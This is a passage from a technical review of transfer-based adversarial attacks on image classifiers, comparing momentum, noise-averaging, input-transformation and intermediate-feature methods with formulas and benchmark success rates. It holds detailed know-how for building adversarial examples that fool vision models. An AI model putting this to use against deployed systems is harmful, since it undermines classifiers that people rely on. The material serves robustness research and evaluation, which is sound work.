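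Wang, Lin and colleagues also tried sampling along the accumulated momentum, which worked considerably less well, perhaps because the momentum contains too much old information. Sampling random neighbours was considerably worse on undefended victim models and slightly better on adversarially trained ones. But they drew those neighbours from within a single step of the current image, 1.6 per pixel value, and variance tuning works best on undefended models with a range fifteen times as wide. The test therefore shows little about how well random sampling can work.

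The gradient relevance attack, or GRA, from Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, drops the lag. It computes the gradient at the current image and the average ḡₜ at 20 random neighbours, measures their cosine similarity s, and passes this mixture to the momentum sum:

s · ∇ₓL(x′ₜ, y) + (1 − s) · ḡₜ

If the two gradients agree, the current one gets most of the weight. If they are unrelated, s is near 0 and the attack relies almost entirely on the neighbours. GRA also multiplies a pixel value's step by 0.94 each time the value reverses direction. Zhu and colleagues found that in MI-FGSM more than half of the pixel values were still changing direction between steps at the end of the attack.

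GRA did best with β = 3.5, so its noise can move a pixel value by up to 56. Variance tuning keeps the current raw gradient at full weight, while GRA reduces that weight when the neighbours' gradients differ from it. That may be why GRA benefits from a much wider noise range than variance tuning.

### Success and cost

Wang and colleagues include all three attacks in their 2026 benchmark. The gradient counts below are for the settings in the original papers, and the last two columns exclude the surrogate.

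| Attack | Gradients per step | Published average (%) | Seven undefended victims (%) | Five defended victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| VMI-FGSM (variance tuning) | 21 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 40.8 |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 54.7 | 58.3 | 40.6 |
| GRA | 21 | 67.9 | 71.7 | 56.6 |

EMI-FGSM scores slightly higher than variance tuning with about half the gradients, but its advantage comes from convolutional victim models. It scores 84.7% on VGG-16, against 70.8% for variance tuning, but 25.2% against 31.9% on the vision transformer ViT. GRA reaches 46.3% on ViT, about three times MI-FGSM's 14.5%. GRA and variance tuning need the same number of gradients per step, so the number of gradients cannot explain the gap between them. GRA's wider sampling, weighting and shrinking steps could each contribute.

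The comparison with MI-FGSM, however, is unequal, because a ten-step attack needs 10 gradients with momentum alone, 110 with EMI-FGSM and 210 with variance tuning or GRA. When Yun and colleagues timed an attack that already used five transformed copies per step, variance tuning raised that to 105 and increased the time per image from 0.72 to 11.29 seconds. The delay may not matter much in practice, since an attacker can prepare the examples in advance, but it matters for judging methods. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) argues that researchers should compare attacks at the same number of copies per step, since otherwise a better score may reflect only a larger average.

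The gains from extra copies level off, as the one-dimensional example suggests. Variance tuning improved only slowly beyond 20 neighbours, and EMI-FGSM beyond 11 points. GRA's success rate on undefended victims also levelled off at about 20, but on adversarially trained victims it was still rising at 50. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) found large gains up to about 15 samples for every method it tested. Beyond that, GRA kept improving but variance tuning did not. GRA's wide sampling range may leave more sampling error for extra copies to remove.

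### Averaging over space and over time

Momentum uses only one gradient from each image that the attack has already passed through. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that these gradients are nearly unrelated, so their sum is still noisy in the first few steps. Input averaging provides many gradients even at the first step, except in variance tuning, which uses each step's samples only at the next step. The sampled points can also lie in any direction and much further apart. Successive images in a ten-step attack differ by at most 1.6 per pixel value, while the noise can reach 24 in variance tuning and 56 in GRA.

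"Space" here means the space of possible images, whereas Wang, Yan and Wei (2022), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, use it to mean positions within one image. Their attack uses ordinary momentum and also stabilizes each pixel's gradient with information from the surrounding regions.

Momentum and input averaging work better together than either does alone. Wu and colleagues compared them in six pairings of ImageNet models, with five steps per attack. The average success rate was about 58% with momentum alone, 70% with input averaging alone and 81% with both. Momentum alone used five gradients per image and the other two attacks used 100, so the 12-point gap between momentum and input averaging is not a fair comparison. Adding momentum to input averaging raised success by 11 points with no extra gradients. Part of that gain may come from reducing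 sampling error, because each step uses new noise. If the image changes little between steps, averaging over five steps of 20 copies is like averaging over 100 copies at once, which would cut the error from 0.6 to 0.3 in the one-dimensional example.

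## Which changes to the image are worth averaging over?

Besides adding random noise, an attacker can make the copies for gradient averaging by resizing the image, shifting it, darkening it, cutting it into blocks or mixing in part of another picture. These changes can alter pixel values far more than noise does and still leave an image that the surrogate recognises. For example, moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes the values along it by 255, while even GRA's wide noise changes a value by at most 56.

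Altering the image is also equivalent to altering the model. If f is the surrogate and T is a transformation, feeding T(x) to f gives the same output as feeding x to a new model that applies T and then f. Guo, Liu and colleagues call this "model augmentation" in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (2025). The name is an analogy with data augmentation, which means training a network on altered copies of its images so that it does better on new ones. Averaging the gradient over several transformations therefore resembles attacking several surrogates at once, although these surrogates share all their weights and differ less than separately trained networks would.

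Guo, Liu and colleagues argue that the new models resemble the victims. They define the distance between two models as the difference between their average losses on ordinary images. The surrogate and the victims all classify well, so their losses are all small and so are the distances between them. This measure is too coarse to support the argument well, because two networks with the same average loss are at distance zero even if they fail on different images and have unrelated gradients. The argument does suggest a sensible condition, which is that the surrogate should still classify the transformed images well.

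### Resizing: one random copy or several

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed the first of these attacks, now usually called DI. At each step, with probability p, DI resizes the 299-by-299 image to a random size between 299 and 329 pixels and randomly pads it with zeros to 330 by 330. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. It then computes a single gradient rather than averaging several within the step. The backward pass runs through the padding and resizing, so the gradient ends up at the original pixel positions.

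A ten-step attack tries at most ten of the more than 10,000 combinations of size and position, but one copy per step can still help because the perturbation is a sum of steps. A pixel value moves furthest if its gradient has the same sign for most of the copies, and it goes back and forth if the sign depends on the size or position of the image.

Xie and colleagues expected DI to improve transfer because data augmentation reduces overfitting in training and because simple image transformations can stop ordinary adversarial examples from working. A perturbation that survives these transformations should therefore depend less on the details of one network. They tested this on 5,000 images with ε = 15. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the victim, I-FGSM succeeded on 14.8% of images, DI on 35.5%, momentum on 36.6%, and DI with momentum on 63.9%. The two gains also roughly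 added up in their other pairings of undefended models.

They set p to 0.5. With p = 1, the examples transferred much better but fooled the surrogate less often, since the attack never used the unaltered image. They also tried rotating and flipping the image, but neither worked as well as resizing and padding.

The diversity ensemble method (DEM) averages the gradients at five resized and padded copies of the image in every step. Its size settings run from 340 to 500 pixels, well beyond DI's. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the published average success rate is 49.6% for DI and 68.1% for DEM. Averaging and the wider range of sizes could each have contributed to the gain.

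### Shifting and scaling

The translation-invariant method, TI, is meant to average the gradient over copies shifted by a few pixels. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 copies, and so 49 gradients per step. TI computes only the gradient at the unshifted image and blurs it with a small grid of weights. Zhu (2024), in *Learning to Transform*, used weights that fall off with distance as a Gaussian:

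W̃ᵢⱼ = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²),

divided by their sum so that they add up to 1.

To use a shifted copy's gradient on the original image, the attacker has to shift the gradient back. If every copy had the same gradient, position by position, before this step, the average would be a blurred version of that gradient. Blurring a single gradient is therefore an accurate shortcut only under that assumption. If shifting the image had no effect on the network's output, the gradient would move with the image, so shifting it back would restore the original gradient and averaging would change nothing.

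TI is therefore easier to understand as a way of smoothing the perturbation. Neighbouring entries of a blurred gradient tend to have the same sign, so the perturbation forms patches. A patch several pixels wide still mostly overlaps itself after a one-pixel shift. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, found that adversarial perturbations often have poor translation invariance, meaning their effect depends on their exact position on the image.

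Blurring does not reliably help against undefended victims. TI's published average in the 2026 benchmark is 38.8%, half a point above MI-FGSM's, but its gains come from defended models, and on the seven undefended victims it is three points behind. Two other tests, both with Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the victim, gave opposite results. In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) measured 48.8% for TI and 43.6% for momentum alone, while Zhu measured 42.3% and 49.3%. The width of the blur may account for some of the difference.

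The scale-invariant method, SI, changes the brightness of the image and not its size. Lin and colleagues proposed it together with NI-FGSM, having found that networks respond in much the same way when all pixel values shrink by the same factor. SI averages the gradient over m copies:

ḡₜ = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x′ₜ / 2ⁱ, y), for i = 0, …, m − 1.

With the usual m = 5, the copies' pixel values are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of the original. The copies are weighted unequally because dividing x′ₜ by 2ⁱ inside the loss also divides that copy's gradient by 2ⁱ, by the chain rule. If the network were equally sensitive to all five copies, the unaltered image would supply just over half of the total gradient and the faintest copy about 3%. SI averages 47.9% in the benchmark, slightly less than DI, even though it needs five gradients per step and DI needs one.

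### Mixing in another image

DI, TI and SI all work on a single image. Wang, He and colleagues wanted to bring in information from other classes, and began with mixup, a method of data augmentation that blends two images and their labels:

x̃ = λ · x + (1 − λ) · x₂, with label λ · y + (1 − λ) · y₂.

Adding mixup to MI-FGSM lowered its success rate on the Inception v3 surrogate from 100% to 71.8% and barely changed it on Inception v4, from 43.6% to 44.2%. Wang, He and colleagues suspected that the second image could take up so much of the blend that the gradient no longer suited the first, and that the second label added a gradient for a class unrelated to the attack. They did not test these causes separately.

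Their own attack, Admix, removes both. It adds only a small share of the second image and keeps the label of the first:

x̃ = γ · (x + η · x₂).

At each step it draws m₂ images from other classes, makes m₁ scaled copies of each mixture, and averages over all of them:

ḡₜ = 1/(m₁m₂) · Σ Σᵢ ∇ₓL(γᵢ · (x′ₜ + η · x₂), y),

where the first sum runs over the m₂ added images. The standard settings are η = 0.2, m₂ = 3, m₁ = 5 and γᵢ = 1/2ⁱ, which makes fifteen gradients per step. With η = 0, Admix becomes SI.

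With the same surrogate and victim, Admix reached 82.6%, compared with 69.4% for SI and 64.3% for DI. In the 2026 benchmark it averages 56.6%, nearly nine points above SI. But Admix uses three times as many gradients as SI, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the added images.

*Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability* (2023) proposes that content from other classes might help because adversarial examples transfer better when they lie where the decision boundaries of several classes meet, and Admix tends to move them towards such points. Near these points, an example is close to several wrong classes even if the victim's boundaries differ slightly from the surrogate's.

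SI fades an image along a line towards the all-zero image. The path-augmented method (PAM), from *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023), adds lines towards other single-colour images. Three values per colour channel give 27 candidate colours. PAM ranks these by how well attacks along each line transfer on a set of development images, then combines the gradients from the best ones. Although a plain colour contains no object from another class, PAM averages 55.8% in the benchmark, within a point of Admix. Admix does better on vision transformers (32.5% against 27.1% on ViT), and PAM does better on the convolutional Inception-v3 (73.3% against 67.7%). Content from other classes may therefore help on some victims, but much of Admix's gain could come from more varied copies. A stricter test would replace the added images with patterns of equal strength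 that show no object.

### When the surrogate no longer recognises the image

A transformation is too strong if the surrogate can no longer recognize the original object in the transformed copy. The probability of the correct class is then already close to zero, and the gradient for lowering it further has little to do with the features that identify the object.

Copies that the surrogate cannot recognise can also dominate the average, because the cross-entropy gradient tends to be larger when the surrogate gives the true class a low probability. Admix and similar attacks normalise the gradient only after averaging, so at the first step one unrecognisable copy could outweigh nearly fifty that the surrogate classifies with 98% confidence. The imbalance shrinks once the attack has made the surrogate misclassify most of the copies. SI is partly protected, because the gradient from its faintest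 copy is divided by sixteen.

With Mixup, the attack's success rate on its own surrogate fell to 71.8%, which suggests that Mixup changes the image too much. Its success on other models hardly changed, so a transformation can weaken the attack on the surrogate well before it weakens transfer. More recent attacks alter the image much more heavily than DI or SI and transfer better.

### Changing parts of the image separately

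Resizing or darkening affects the whole image in the same way. The structure invariant attack (SIA) instead divides the image into a three-by-three grid and applies a randomly chosen operation to each block, such as a shift, flip, rotation, scaling, noise or dropping pixels. Even seven options per block allow more than 40 million combinations across the nine blocks. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) divides the image into four blocks, shuffles them and rotates them slightly. Both attacks average over 20 copies per step.

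These changes break up the image's layout but leave the detail inside each block largely intact. Wang and colleagues explain BSR's success using attention heatmaps, which show the regions a model uses to make its prediction. These regions differ between models, and shuffling makes the heatmaps more consistent.

SIA averages 71.1% in the benchmark and BSR 74.0%. Both use almost exactly as many gradients as variance tuning and GRA, which average over noise, so comparing the four is a fairly clean test of what transformations add. On the seven undefended victims, variance tuning scores 54.6%, GRA 71.7%, SIA 81.0% and BSR 84.5%. DEM reaches 76.4% with five gradients per step, fewer than a quarter as many as GRA.

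Averaging over more copies helps little if the transformation hardly changes the surrogate's input. MaskBlock divides the image into blocks and hides one block per copy. In Zhu's tests, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it used 16 copies per step and averaged 57.0% across ten models. Momentum alone averaged 54.3%, and DI averaged 69.6% with a single copy. Hiding one-sixteenth of an image leaves the rest unchanged, so most of the copies probably have similar gradients.

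### Choosing the transformations during the attack

SIA and BSR choose their transformations by a fixed procedure, while L2T adjusts its procedure for each image as the attack runs. L2T comes from *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), the paper that contains Zhu's comparisons. Its pool has ten kinds of operation at various strengths, including rotation, scaling, resizing, padding, masking, shuffling blocks and mixing in other images. Each operation has a probability of being chosen.

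At every step, L2T samples several combinations of operations, applies them to copies of the image, and updates the adversarial example using the average of the gradients at those copies. It then updates the sampling probabilities by gradient ascent, so that combinations that help the attack are more likely to be sampled at the next step. A full search would find the best probabilities and the best adversarial example together. L2T approximates this by taking one step on the probabilities for each step on the image.

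Most of L2T's advantage seems to come from combining operations. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and one operation per copy, L2T averaged 82.6% across Zhu's ten models, about the same as BSR's 83.0%. The average rose to 90.0% with two operations, 91.2% with three and 91.8% with four, so transfer had not yet started to fall. L2T had the highest average with each of Zhu's ten surrogates, and it averages 76.4% in the 2026 benchmark.

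### Random transformations with random noise

Guo, Liu and colleagues dropped the learning and relied on chance. Their attack, OPS, short for operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation, combines transformations with noise. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Draw Nₑ random perturbations from ranges between 0.5ε and 3ε, so that the widest noise can change a pixel value by 48.
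3. For each perturbation, draw Nₚ transformations, add the perturbation to the image, and compute the gradient at each transformed copy.
4. Average all Nₑ · Nₚ + 1 gradients and pass the result to the momentum sum.

The basic transformations are common data augmentations, SI's scaling and DI's resizing and padding. OPS chains up to four of them and draws equally from chains of each length, so that both mild and strong changes are well represented. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) attributes OPS's efficiency to choosing new random transformations at every step, which it says makes the gradients more diverse.

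For images, Guo, Liu and colleagues found that raising Nₑ or Nₚ helped about equally for the same total computation. But OPS draws new transformations for every perturbation, so a larger Nₑ adds both noise and transformations, and the result does not mean that noise is as useful as transformations. In a version for three-dimensional point clouds, which used mostly rigid movements, raising Nₚ helped less than raising Nₑ. The researchers suspected that the transformations were too similar.

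### The ranking and its cost

OPS leads the benchmark's input transformations by a wide margin, with a published average of 91.2%. The table lists success rates and the number of gradients. The gradient counts for SI, DEM, Admix, SIA and BSR come from Zhu's comparison, and the last column excludes the surrogate.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Published average (%) | Seven undefended victims (%) |
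|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, no transformation | 1 | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| TI | 1 | 38.8 | 31.1 |
| SI | 5 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| DI | 1 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Admix | 15 | 56.6 | 61.1 |
| DEM | 5 | 68.1 | 76.4 |
| SIA | 20 | 71.1 | 81.0 |
| BSR | 20 | 74.0 | 84.5 |
| L2T | one per sampled combination | 76.4 | 85.5 |
| OPS | 26 by default, up to 901 | 91.2 | 96.5 |

In the lower half of the table, the number of gradients an attack computes does not explain its rank. DI adds almost 17 points to momentum on undefended victims with no extra gradients, and DEM beats Admix with a third as many. The eight attacks from TI to L2T rank in the same order in Zhu's tests, which use ResNet-18 as the surrogate, so the order does not depend on one laboratory's code or one surrogate.

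The ranking changes when the surrogate is a vision transformer. With Swin as the surrogate, Zhu measured averages of 41.6% for momentum alone, 48.5% for SI, 51.1% for Admix and 71.2% for DI. Scaling and mixing helped much less than resizing. DI also slightly outperformed Admix when the surrogate was ViT or PiT. BSR and L2T remained strong, at 84.0% and 93.6%.

Computation matters a great deal for the methods at the top of the table. OPS needs 26 gradients per step at its default setting, Nₑ = Nₚ = 5, but Guo, Liu and colleagues also ran it with 101 and 901. Over ten steps, these settings use 260, 1,010 and 9,010 gradients per image, compared with 10 for DI and 200 for BSR. The table below gives averages over the seven undefended victims in their own tests, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate.

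| Attack | Gradients per step | Seven undefended victims (%) | On ViT alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 20 | 74.7 | 41.1 |
| SIA | 20 | 75.9 | 42.5 |
| L2T | one per sampled combination | 79.0 | 51.6 |
| OPS, default | 26 | 81.1 | 58.7 |
| OPS, Nₑ = Nₚ = 10 | 101 | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| OPS, Nₑ = Nₚ = 30 | 901 | 91.3 | 76.3 |

At its default setting, OPS is about two points ahead of L2T and five or six ahead of SIA and BSR. Its lead over L2T grows to nine points with 101 gradients per step and twelve with 901. In the 2026 benchmark, the lead is eleven points. Wang and colleagues give each attack's settings only in their published code, and the surrogate and some of the victims differ, but an eleven-point lead is much more consistent with 101 or 901 gradients per step than with the default. OPS's 91.2% should therefore not count as evidence that its transformations are fifteen points better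 than L2T's.

With equal compute, even the order of the top two attacks, L2T and OPS, is uncertain. Zhu's L2T reached 63.7% on ViT with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, twelve points more than Guo, Liu and colleagues measured for the same attack and five more than they measured for default OPS. At short running times, OPS did worse than DI and DEM, which both lay above its curve when Guo, Liu and colleagues plotted success on ViT against running time. The researchers explained that most of the transformations in OPS's pool are less effective than DI's resizing, and that an attack drawing only a few of them often misses the resizing.

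OPS has the advantage when the attacker can compute many gradients per step, because its large pool provides more distinct copies. But extra gradients eventually stop helping it too. On ViT, its success rate was 74.6% with 226 gradients per step, 75.3% with 401 and 75.0% with 626.

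## What is gained by attacking a network's inner layers, and several of them at once?

Momentum and input averaging keep the surrogate's loss, which depends only on the network's output. A feature-level attack replaces that loss with an objective computed from intermediate features.

We can split the surrogate f at some layer into h, which turns the image into features, and g, which turns those features into class scores, so f(x) = g(h(x)). Feature-level attacks assume that different networks compute similar features and differ mainly in how they turn them into scores. If so, a perturbation that disrupts a shared feature should harm any victim that relies on it, while one that only raises the surrogate's loss may exploit details of g that other networks don't share. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, assume that different networks share critical features. Li,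 Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, write only that networks "might share" their lower layers' representations.

### Evidence for the middle layers

Most of the evidence comes from running one attack at several depths. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) did this with Inception v3. Attacks on deep layers fooled the surrogate most often, but attacks on middle layers transferred best. The paper suggests this is because shallow features have little influence on the output, while attacks on deep features overfit the surrogate. *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested five layers each of Inception v3 and VGG-16, and attacks on the middle transferred best in both.

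An attacker without access to the victim can't run such a test on it, but *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) found that an attacker can choose a nearly optimal layer without knowing any transfer results.

These experiments show which layers are best to attack, but they don't compare the features of two networks, so the premise of shared features remains an inference. Li and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing it with ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. While running I-FGSM on the surrogate, they replaced either the pattern of active and inactive units or the gradient at the output with the victim's when calculating the gradient in g. Both replacements improved transfer a great deal, so differences in the later layers hinder transfer. However, they didn't swap h for comparison, and all the networks had the same architecture.

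### Pushing features along a known direction

The intermediate level attack (ILA) starts from a finished adversarial example and improves it. A first attack, such as I-FGSM, runs for u steps and produces x′ᵤ. The change it caused in the features becomes the guide:

v = h(x′ᵤ) − h(x).

A second attack then looks for the image within ε of the original that maximises

v · (h(x′) − h(x)),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With v = (3, 4), repeating the original feature change scores 25 and doubling it scores 50. A change of (10, 0) scores 30, although it points elsewhere. ILA therefore rewards large changes that only roughly follow the guide, and Li and colleagues blame this drift for some of its failures.

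A weaker first attack can produce a better guide. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) tested transfer between a VGG-19 and a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Running I-FGSM for more steps produced examples that transferred better on their own, but the results of earlier steps made better guides.

The same paper replaces the single guide with one fitted to the whole first attack. At every step t, the attacker records the feature change dₜ = h(x′ₜ) − h(x) and the loss Lₜ, and looks for a vector w for which w · dₜ predicts Lₜ. There are far more features than steps, so many vectors fit perfectly. Ridge regression settles the choice by penalising long ones:

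minimise Σₜ (w · dₜ − Lₜ)² + c · ‖w‖².

The second stage maximises w · (h(x′) − h(x)). If the penalty c is very large, w points along the sum of all the dₜ, each weighted by its loss, whereas ILA uses only the last dₜ.

*An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022) develops this into ILA++. On ImageNet with ε = 16/255, ILA++ had an average success rate of 88.57% over ten victim models, compared with 87.45% for ILA. It did better on every victim, by 0.3 to 2.2 points, and gained the most on the two that were hardest to fool. The better guide is therefore a useful but small refinement.

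### Suppressing the features that matter

ILA moves features wherever the first attack moved them. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) first estimates how much each feature supports the correct class and then suppresses the important ones. If s is the surrogate's score for the true class before conversion to a probability, the weights are

w = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₕ s(Mᵢ ⊙ x),

where each Mᵢ is a random mask that sets some pixels to zero and ∇ₕ means the gradient with respect to the features. The attack then minimises Σⱼ wⱼ · hⱼ(x′). A feature with a positive weight supports the true class, so the attack lowers it. It raises features with negative weights.

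Masking serves the same purpose here as input averaging in attacks on the output. A feature of the object should keep its weight when a random tenth of the pixels is masked, while gradient noise should average out. FIA computes the weights once, before the attack begins, so its objective is linear in the features and pushes them in the same direction at every step.

A plain gradient can be a poor measure of a feature's importance. Suppose the score rises by one point per unit of a feature z until z = 1 and is flat beyond that. At z = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature contributes one point to the score. Path attribution fixes this by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual value. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives the correct contribution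 of 1.

The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) applies this to intermediate features. For a baseline image x₀, such as a black one, the attribution of feature j is approximately

Aⱼ = (hⱼ(x′) − hⱼ(x₀)) · (1/n) · Σₘ ∂s/∂hⱼ,

with the gradients taken at n evenly spaced images between x₀ and x. NAA minimises the positive attributions and strengthens the negative ones, with a factor γ to balance the two groups. If γ = 1 and the attributions enter the sum unaltered, this is FIA's objective with path-averaged weights, apart from a constant.

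### Momentum on the feature weights

Once the attack has altered the image, weights computed on the original may no longer describe what the surrogate relies on. He and colleagues therefore recompute them at every step and accumulate them, in an attack called FMAA:

βₜ₊₁ = λ · βₜ + wₜ / ‖wₜ‖₁.

Here wₜ is the masked average at the current image, and the attack minimises Σⱼ βⱼ · hⱼ(x′). FMAA's formula takes wₜ from the training loss, but only the true-class score makes sense when the attack minimises this sum, because lowering features that raise the loss would help the surrogate classify the image correctly. FMAA also uses ordinary momentum on the input gradient, so it keeps two running sums, one for which features matter and one for which way to move the pixels.

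He and colleagues set λ to 1.1, so after ten steps the first set of weights counts 2.4 times as much as the last. Transfer improved as λ rose from 0, was best between 1.0 and 1.5, and then fell. The attack recomputes the weights even at λ = 0, so the improvement over λ = 0 comes from accumulating the weights, not from extra gradients.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the average success rate against eight other undefended networks was 37.3% for momentum alone, 74.5% for FIA and 84.5% for FMAA. With VGG-16, whose examples already transferred very well, the rate was 95.5% for FIA and only slightly higher, 97.4%, for FMAA. FMAA also requires more computation. At each of ten steps, it computes 30 masked gradients and one gradient for the pixels, for a total of 310. FIA with the same number of masks would need about 40.

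### Attacking several layers

The choice of a layer is a gamble, and the obvious hedge is to attack several. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, or TAP, did so in 2018. In simplified form it maximises

L(x′, y) + a · Σₗ ‖hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)‖² + b · R(x′ − x),

where hₗ(x) stands for the features at layer l and the sum runs over all layers. The last term, R, is the size of the perturbation after smoothing with a small grid of weights. It favours perturbations whose neighbouring values don't cancel out. Because of this term, a good result for TAP cannot be credited to the layers alone. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) took the opposite approach and perturbed features at one well-chosen layer.

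Wang and colleagues describe the multi-feature attention attack (MFAA) as gathering gradients recursively from deeper layers to shallower ones and using them to build guidance maps. The weights on shallow features therefore reflect what matters in the deeper layers, whereas TAP treats every change in a shallow feature as equally useful.

When an attack adds up objectives from several layers, the layer with the largest gradient can dominate the sum. Suppose the objective at layer A has the input gradient (10, −8) over two pixel values, and the objective at layer B has (−1, 1). The raw sum is (9, −7), and both of its signs, (+, −), match layer A's gradient. Scaled to unit length, the gradients are about (0.78, −0.62) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their sum is (0.07, 0.08), with signs (+, +), so the sign for the second pixel value now matches layer B's gradient.

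Neither answer is obviously right. A raw sum depends on the scale of each layer's features, which is arbitrary. In a network whose activation function only zeroes out negative values, one can multiply a layer's features by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing any output, yet that layer's term in TAP grows a hundredfold. The sum also depends on layer size, and the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 computes 32 times as many numbers as the last. Scaling to unit length removes both effects, but it gives a useless layer as much influence as a useful one. In the example, the two layers nearly cancel, and the sign function still turns the tiny remainder into a full step.

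### One layer against several

He and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they changed only which layers FMAA attacked. They tried seven combinations of layers for Inception v3 and several for VGG-16. The two best combinations both included layers from the middle of the network, which also did best alone. They plotted the results without listing the numbers and reported no advantage over the best single layer. All their main experiments used one layer.

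They also report results for the feature disruptive attack, which disturbs features at every layer. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it averaged 39.4% on the eight undefended victims, barely above momentum's 37.3% and far below the single-layer FIA. With VGG-16, it did worse than momentum, at 78.7% against 84.1%. Attacking every layer is not enough when the attack ignores which features matter, although these attacks differ in more than which layers they target.

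The largest reported gain is for targeted attacks. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020), a multi-layer attack produced the chosen class two to three times as often as existing feature-level methods and ten times as often as attacks on the output. The paper attributes this gain to information from multiple layers, which made the attack disrupt the features of both the surrogate and victim models much more. The advantage over the baselines stayed about as large when the two models had no training data in common, or label sets that differed by 985 classes. Targeted attacks have low success rates to begin with, so doubling or tripling the rate can still mean few additional images. But guidance from several layers may well matter more for targeted attacks, because reaching a chosen class is a much more specific goal than reaching any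 wrong class.

The gains are smaller for untargeted attacks. The attack in *A Multi-Layer Feature Importance Attack Method Based on Iterative Accumulated Gradients* (Wu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) matched the best competing method on normally trained victim models with less computation, and beat it by 2.6 points on defended ones.

The 2026 benchmark covers many of these attacks, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. RPA and DANAA are single-layer attacks that build on FIA and NAA. RPA masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels, and DANAA follows a curved path to the baseline.

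| Attack | Layers attacked | How it picks the feature change | Published average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack | one | regression on a first attack | 36.8 |
| ILA | one | end point of a first attack | 37.7 |
| MI-FGSM | output only | none | 38.3 |
| FIA | one | gradients over masked copies | 38.6 |
| NAA | one | path attribution | 40.5 |
| TAP | all | any change counts | 47.9 |
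| FMAA | one | FIA's weights with momentum | 48.6 |
| MFAA | several | gradients from deep to shallow | 54.8 |
| DANAA | one | attribution along a curved path | 56.6 |
| RPA | one | gradients over patch-masked copies | 59.5 |
| BFA | one | weights from the course of an attack | 71.6 |

Gaps of a point or two in this table mean little, because the published averages for ILA and FIA are lower than the averages of their per-model figures. Those figures average 39.4% for ILA and 41.0% for FIA, which would put ILA slightly ahead of momentum.

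MFAA beats FMAA by six points, but RPA and DANAA beat MFAA while attacking only one layer, so the choice of weights evidently matters more than the number of layers. FIA and RPA differ mainly in the shape of their masks, yet their scores are 21 points apart. BFA, the black-box feature-driven attack, keeps the general form of FIA's loss but takes its weights from the intermediate images of an I-FGSM run. BFA uses these weights to separate features peculiar to the surrogate from those other models are likely to use, and it treats positive and negative features differently.

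FIA's weak results on the benchmark are hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' results, where it doubled momentum's success rate. The choice of victims may partly explain the difference, since their undefended victims were all convolutional networks, while four of the benchmark's seven are transformers. On ViT, FIA scores 12.6% and ILA 12.8%, both below momentum's 14.5%. But FIA gains only 3 to 13 points even on the benchmark's convolutional victims, so the surrogate or the choice of layer probably matters too.

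TAP shows the largest gap between architectures. It disturbs every layer of ResNet-50 and scores above 93% on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, where momentum alone reaches 57.9% and 53.4%, but only 15.2% on ViT. The features it disturbs may therefore be shared more among convolutional networks than among image classifiers in general. BFA's 52.7% on ViT suggests that some features are common to both kinds of network and that an attack can find them with suitable weights.

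### Several layers or several networks?

A multi-layer attack combines several signals from one network, whereas an ensemble attack combines signals from several networks by averaging their predicted probabilities, class scores or losses (*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, 2025). An attacker who can't download these networks has to train each one separately, which takes a lot of computation. Ghost Networks avoids the extra training by making variants of a single network. It applies dropout throughout the network, switching off random units, and randomly rescales the skip connections, which carry features past a layer.

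In the benchmark, an ordinary ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 fools the victims on an average of 66.8% of images, compared with 43.9% for Ghost Networks. The gap is partly due to the benchmark counting all four ensemble members as victims. Ghost Networks apparently used variants of ResNet-50 alone, since it fools ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images and the other three much less often. On the nine remaining victims, the ensemble averages 52.2%, Ghost Networks 30.1% and momentum on ResNet-50 27.7%. Separately trained networks therefore still lead by 22 points, while the ghost variants add little to the original network. The variants are made by switching off units, which leaves the learned weights in place, so they probably share most of the original's peculiarities.

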